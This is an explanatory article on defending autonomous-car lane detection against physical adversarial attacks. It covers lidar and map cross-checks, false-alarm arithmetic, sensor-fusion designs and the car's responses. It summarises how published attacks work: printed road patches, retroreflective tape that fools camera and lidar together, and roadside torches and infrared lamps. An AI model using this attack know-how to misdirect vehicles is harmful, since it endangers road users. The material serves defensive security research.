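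$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{lidar agrees} \mid \text{genuine line})}{P(\text{lidar agrees} \mid \text{false line})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability that lidar agrees with a genuine line divided by the probability that it agrees with a camera-only mark. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the values here are invented. If lidar agrees with 95% of genuine lines and 5% of camera-only marks, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If one camera line in 1,000 is false, lidar agreement raises the odds that a line is genuine from 999 to 1 to about 19,000 to 1.

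When lidar disagrees, the ratio is 0.05/0.95 and the odds fall to about 53 to 1. The line is still 98% likely to be genuine, because false lines were so rare at the start.

Lidar would probably agree with a line of good marking tape about as often as with a genuine line, so for tape the ratio falls to about 1 and agreement provides no evidence. The software can't tell in advance which kind of false line it will face, so the overall ratio depends on the mix. If one false line in ten is good tape, the ratio is 6.8, and if half are, it is 1.9. Wide use of the cross-check would probably increase the share of tape, since attackers would have a reason to switch to it.

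### Errors with a common cause

The 95% and 5% must apply to lines the camera has already detected. Figures for lidar alone can replace them only if conditional independence holds, and it might fail for several reasons.

Suppose 4% of lines are too worn for either sensor to detect, and each sensor misses 1% of the rest at random. Each sensor then misses about 5% of lines. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same line 0.25% of the time. Because wear affects both sensors, they both miss the same line 4% of the time, 16 times as often.

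Water and traffic are also shared causes. *Deep Multi-Sensor Lane Detection* (Bai, Mattyus and colleagues, 2019) shows three failures of a system that used both sensors. In one, heavy rain cut visibility; in another, large vehicles hid the road from both sensors; and in the third, the lane boundary had no paint.

Training data can also link the two sensors. A camera network trained on lidar-made labels, like those of Garnett and colleagues, may learn to ignore lines that lidar recorded poorly. Its agreement with lidar would then partly reflect its training.

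Safety features can also share software, and a second feature adds little protection if it takes its input from the first. When Sato and colleagues fed false lane data to a Toyota Camry, the lane departure warning did not activate because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering.

An attacker who chooses the material is the worst of these causes. Weather and wear affect the camera and lidar to different degrees, but an attacker who lays retroreflective tape makes both sensors wrong in the same place.

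### Many sweeps of one worn line

A lidar that turns ten times a second sweeps the same stretch of road repeatedly as the car approaches, so the sweeps are not independent tests and their ratios should not simply be multiplied. If the software multiplied them, five misses would multiply the odds by $(1/19)^5$, or about one in 2.5 million, and it would reject a genuine worn line within half a second.

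The mistake is that a line too worn for one sweep is too worn for the next. If 4% of genuine lines are always invisible to lidar and it misses the rest 1% of the time at random, the probability of $n$ misses in a row is

$$P(n \text{ misses} \mid \text{genuine line}) = 0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.01^n$$

This is about 5% for one sweep and never drops below 4%. If lidar fails to match 95% of camera-only marks however often it sweeps them, the likelihood ratio falls from about 1/19 after one sweep to no lower than about 1/24 after many. Extra sweeps rule out random noise but add almost no other evidence.

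Moving on to a new section of line helps more, but the benefit is limited because the next 16 m is likely to be in a similar state. Crews usually paint a long stretch at once, and the same ploughs and tyres wear it down.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

Suppose that the camera and lidar disagree in 5% of a million checks for reasons other than an attack, and that one of the million falls on a road section that somebody has attacked. The system would raise about 50,000 false alarms. Even if the attack were certain to trigger an alarm, only about one alarm in 50,000 would be real.

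If each check covers 16 m of road, a million checks cover 16,000 km, which is roughly a year's driving for one car. A false alarm would occur every 320 m on average, or every 12 seconds at 100 km/h. Cutting this to one a year would require a false alarm rate of one in a million checks.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the disagreement persists. Requiring three misses in a row would cut 50,000 false alarms to 125 if misses were independent, but about 40,000 would remain if most of them come from worn stretches, as in the example above. A car at 100 km/h also takes 1.7 seconds to cross three 16 m stretches, and the Dirty Road patches pushed a car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds. Waiting is therefore practical only if the lidar can make the comparison well ahead of the car.

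A more flexible method adds up disagreement over time. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used it against false GPS signals that shift a self-driving car's estimate of its own position. They compared two values for the car's distance from the centre of its lane. One came from a camera's lane detector, and the other from a positioning system that combined GPS, lidar and motion sensors. With $r_i$ as the difference between them at step $i$, the running total is

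$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b)$$

Subtracting the allowance $b$ lowers the total while the two sources roughly agree, and the software raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. The total usually falls back after a single large error but keeps growing if the sources differ steadily.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 562 attack traces built from real driving data. It caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but the test was too small to establish a false-alarm rate near one in a million. If they ran the same number of clean traces, zero alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% per trace.

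In normal driving the two values always stayed within 0.6 m of each other. An allowance that large would be awkward for lane-keeping, because Sato and colleagues calculate that a typical American car leaves its lane after drifting 0.735 m on a highway but only 0.285 m on a local road.

### No line, or a line somewhere else

Many false alarms come from treating every disagreement alike. Lidar often finds nothing where the camera detects a line, and this has many possible causes other than a camera error. It should be rarer for lidar to find a clear line half a metre to one side of the camera's, because wear and dirt remove lines without moving them. The table gives invented probabilities for each result.

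| Lidar result | Genuine line | Camera-only mark, real lines exposed | Camera-only mark, real lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the same place | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| No line | 4.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Line elsewhere | 0.5% | 90% | 5% |

With these values, lidar is 180 times as likely to find a line elsewhere when the camera detects a camera-only mark and the real lines are exposed as when the camera detects a genuine line. Lidar is about equally likely to find no line in these two cases, so that result does not help detect this kind of attack. It does help detect a patch that hides the real lines, because it is 20 times as likely with such a patch as with a genuine line. In a million checks, the 50,000 disagreements that occur without an attack would divide into 45,000 with no line and 5,000 with a line elsewhere.

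Those 5,000 would still far outnumber the attacks. A line can appear in the wrong place because of old paint from a removed marking, roadworks with two sets of lines, or a crash barrier that the software mistakes for paint. Even so, a strong response is better suited to the smaller group.

The lidar may also get no usable returns from the road, for example because a lorry is in the way. The software should then record that the check did not take place.

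Weather changes the values in the table. If lidar on a wet road matches only 30% of genuine lines but still matches 5% of camera-only marks, a match has a ratio of 6 and remains useful. A failure to match has a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so it should barely change the odds. The two results therefore need separate adjustments in rain, because a single lower weight for lidar would get at least one of them wrong.

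Systems for detecting vehicles and other objects already adjust their use of camera and lidar data to suit conditions. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives each sensor a confidence score and rebalances their contributions when one degrades. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates reliability for the whole scene, then selects camera, lidar or combined data for each possible object.

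Such scores mainly address faults such as fog, blur or missing laser beams. A printed road patch leaves the camera image sharp, so a score that tracks image quality might stay high throughout an attack. Shen and colleagues similarly note that an attacker can influence the uncertainty that each source reports for itself.

### Separate detectors or one merged network

All of this assumes that the camera and lidar each produce their own lane estimate. Khan and colleagues call this late fusion and contrast it with early fusion, which combines the data before detection. Many modern networks merge the two streams partway through, so there may be no separate estimates to compare.

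Bai and colleagues' network, for example, aligns five consecutive lidar sweeps and turns them into a bird's-eye view of intensity and height. One part of the network estimates the height of the road surface, and the software projects the camera image onto that surface. A second part processes the camera and lidar views in separate branches, then combines them. The network outputs a score for every 5 cm cell in a 48 m square, with the highest scores at lane boundaries.

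The labels came from detailed maps, so they could include lines that a few sweeps had missed. The table gives average precision over position tolerances from 5 to 45 cm.

| Road | Lidar alone | Camera alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 82.9% | 78.8% | 84.0% |
| City | 76.7% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

Adding the camera to lidar gained only 1.1 points on highways and 1.4 in cities. Combining two sensors with unrelated errors might bring a larger gain, though errors in the maps would also limit the scores. In cities, recall at 25 cm fell from 79.0% to 76.9% when the camera was added. The "camera alone" results aren't fully independent of lidar, because the network still used lidar to estimate the height of the road.

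*FusionLane* (2020) uses one network to find lane markings in the camera image, and the result becomes part of the input to a second network that labels the lidar's bird's-eye view. If the camera network detects a line that isn't there, the second network's input contains that error, so agreement between the two outputs would be poor evidence of paint. Later designs that use both sensors include M²-3DLaneNet and DV-3DLane, both cited in the survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024).

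A car could use both approaches, steering by the merged estimate and running a small lidar-only detector as a check. Bai and colleagues say their network can work with any combination of sensors, so the car could instead run it again without the camera and see whether the estimated lane position changes.

### When only the camera is deceived

There appears to be no published test of a merged lane network on a road with false paint. The closest evidence comes from networks that map the road around a car, including its edges and lane dividers.

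In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) disturbed cameras with a bright torch or a printed board at the roadside. Networks that build maps online tend to predict symmetrical roads, so hiding the start of a turn can make them draw a straight edge instead. A second version makes the turn appear too early. They simulated both versions on 100 recorded scenes with forks, merges and similar layouts, and left the lidar data untouched. They tested one network, GeMap, with cameras alone and with cameras and lidar.

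| Outcome for the planned route | Sensors | No attack | Torch | Printed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot reach its goal | Cameras | 19% | 36% | 39% |
| Cannot reach its goal | Cameras and lidar | 15% | 27% | 26% |
| Crosses a real road edge | Cameras | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Crosses a real road edge | Cameras and lidar | 10% | 18% | 16% |

Lidar prevented about 30% to 50% of the extra failures. The merged network still relied on the misleading camera data in many scenes, even though its lidar data was correct. Accuracy on lane dividers, the part of the map most like painted lines, fell by 1 to 4 points with lidar and by 3 to 6 without it.

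A lidar can often detect a road edge by the shape of its kerb or verge, but it can detect a painted line only by intensity. Lidar might therefore protect a merged lane network less than it protected GeMap. However, the attacks on GeMap removed part of the camera's view, which is a different task from adding a convincing line.

Research on object detection supports the same conclusion. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used patches in the camera image alone to attack six networks that merge camera and lidar data, and all six performed worse. A patch on the road made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects, but the same kind of patch did not disturb DeepInteraction. The effect of an attack evidently depends heavily on how the network combines its inputs.

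Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the camera in five camera-radar systems (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*). Disturbing the images harmed performance far more than disturbing the radar data. They recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking whether the sensors' data are consistent.

Consistency checks can miss false lidar points that agree with the camera image. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues added false lidar points to recorded scenes. When they placed the points without regard to the camera's view, some systems that combined both sensors accepted the false object less than 1% of the time. When they placed the points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, all eight systems tested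 were vulnerable, including the five that used both sensors. A single camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so the false points did not contradict the image.

That trick works less well on a lane line, because if the software knows the shape of the road surface, each spot in the image corresponds to one place on the ground.

The newest attacks still mostly target cameras. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the roadside attack with one or two near-infrared lamps, which people barely notice but cameras record. It targets a car that maps the road with six cameras and no lidar.

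### Checking against a map, or against the image

Sato and colleagues turned to other sources of lane data after simpler defences failed. They had tried five ways of filtering the camera image, including compression, blurring and added noise. Every filter could weaken the attack, but only at settings that also made the car leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that didn't disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

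They then proposed the lidar and map checks but tested neither. They preferred maps mainly because a lidar typically cost $4,000 or more at the time.

Forged tape can't change a map that was surveyed before the attack, an advantage neither sensor has. Map errors also have different causes from sensor errors, since they come mainly from roadworks and mistakes about where the car is. The method of Shen and colleagues suggests how comparing the map with the sensors might work, since it already converts a map position and a camera's lane estimate into the same measure.

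In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) instead checked the camera's lanes against the camera's own image. Their program fits a curve to each detected lane, cuts out the pixels on either side of the curve and straightens them into a small rectangular picture. A three-layer network then classifies the picture by whether it contains a real lane line. If an attack has bent the curve across bare asphalt, the picture should contain mostly asphalt.

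The table shows the share of false lanes that the verifier missed at different settings. The attacker changed either every pixel slightly or a patch about 3 feet square.

| Real lanes wrongly flagged | Whole image, verifier ignored | Whole image, verifier targeted | Patch, verifier targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

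Flagging 5% of real lanes would again produce the 50,000 false alarms. Flagging 1% would produce 10,000, and an attacker who could alter the whole image and targeted the verifier would evade it half the time. The patch results are probably too favourable, because the patches couldn't bend a whole lane, so the researchers gave the verifier the curve the attacker wanted instead of the one the patch produced.

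The verifier would also accept a strip of white tape, since the pixels under the curve look like a line. Its errors overlap with the lane detector's because both use the same image. A more independent test would compare the raw lidar points on the camera's curve with those beside it. If the two tests each flagged 5% of genuine lines independently, they would jointly flag only 0.25%. Worn paint would make that figure too low, because a faint line could fail both tests.

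### What the car does next

Xu and colleagues leave open which response to an alarm is safest. A car could warn the driver, slow down or keep following an older lane estimate.

A correct warning would probably come too late. An average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 69 m, but lidar lane detection has worked reliably only to about 40 m. In Sato and colleagues' Camry tests, the forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never triggered. A false warning does little harm by itself, but frequent false alarms would teach drivers to ignore the warning.

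Slowing down reduces the harm but does not correct the steering. At 4 m/s², the rate Shen and colleagues used, a car at 100 km/h loses about 14 km/h in the first second and needs nearly 100 m to stop. In one set of their highway traces, the car braked but kept using the false position. It still drifted at least 1.9 m, the attacker's goal, in over 75% of cases.

An older lane estimate is safe to use for a short time because roads bend gradually. If a straight road begins to curve with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that continues straight is 0.3 m off after 25 m and 1.25 m off after 50 m. At 100 km/h, the older estimate is therefore safe for about a second. It must also predate the attack, which is harder to ensure if the false curve grows slowly.

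Shen and colleagues combined braking with a change in how much the car trusted each source. While the car stopped in its lane, their software gave source A an uncertainty of

$$u_A = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum D_A}{\sum D_B}} + (1-\lambda)P_A$$

where $\sum D_A$ and $\sum D_B$ are the recent sideways deviations according to the two sources, $P_A$ is the uncertainty that source A reports for itself, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If A has recently shown four times as much deviation as B, the square root is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the car relies more on B. The software does not need to know which source the attacker has reached. With this rule, none of the 562 attacks reached its goal, and only four pushed the car over a lane line before it stopped.

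The same rule could compare the camera's lane with the lidar's, but it would fail if both followed the same forged line. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that limit for simultaneous attacks on their own two sources. Stopping in a live lane is also risky. If false alarms occurred every few hundred metres, the car would have to reserve stopping for strong and lasting evidence, such as a clear lidar line that stays well away from the camera's. If the lidar line were missing on a wet or worn road, a gentler response, such as limiting sudden changes in steering, would make more sense. If cars stopped too readily, attackers could also halt traffic simply by making the two sensors disagree.
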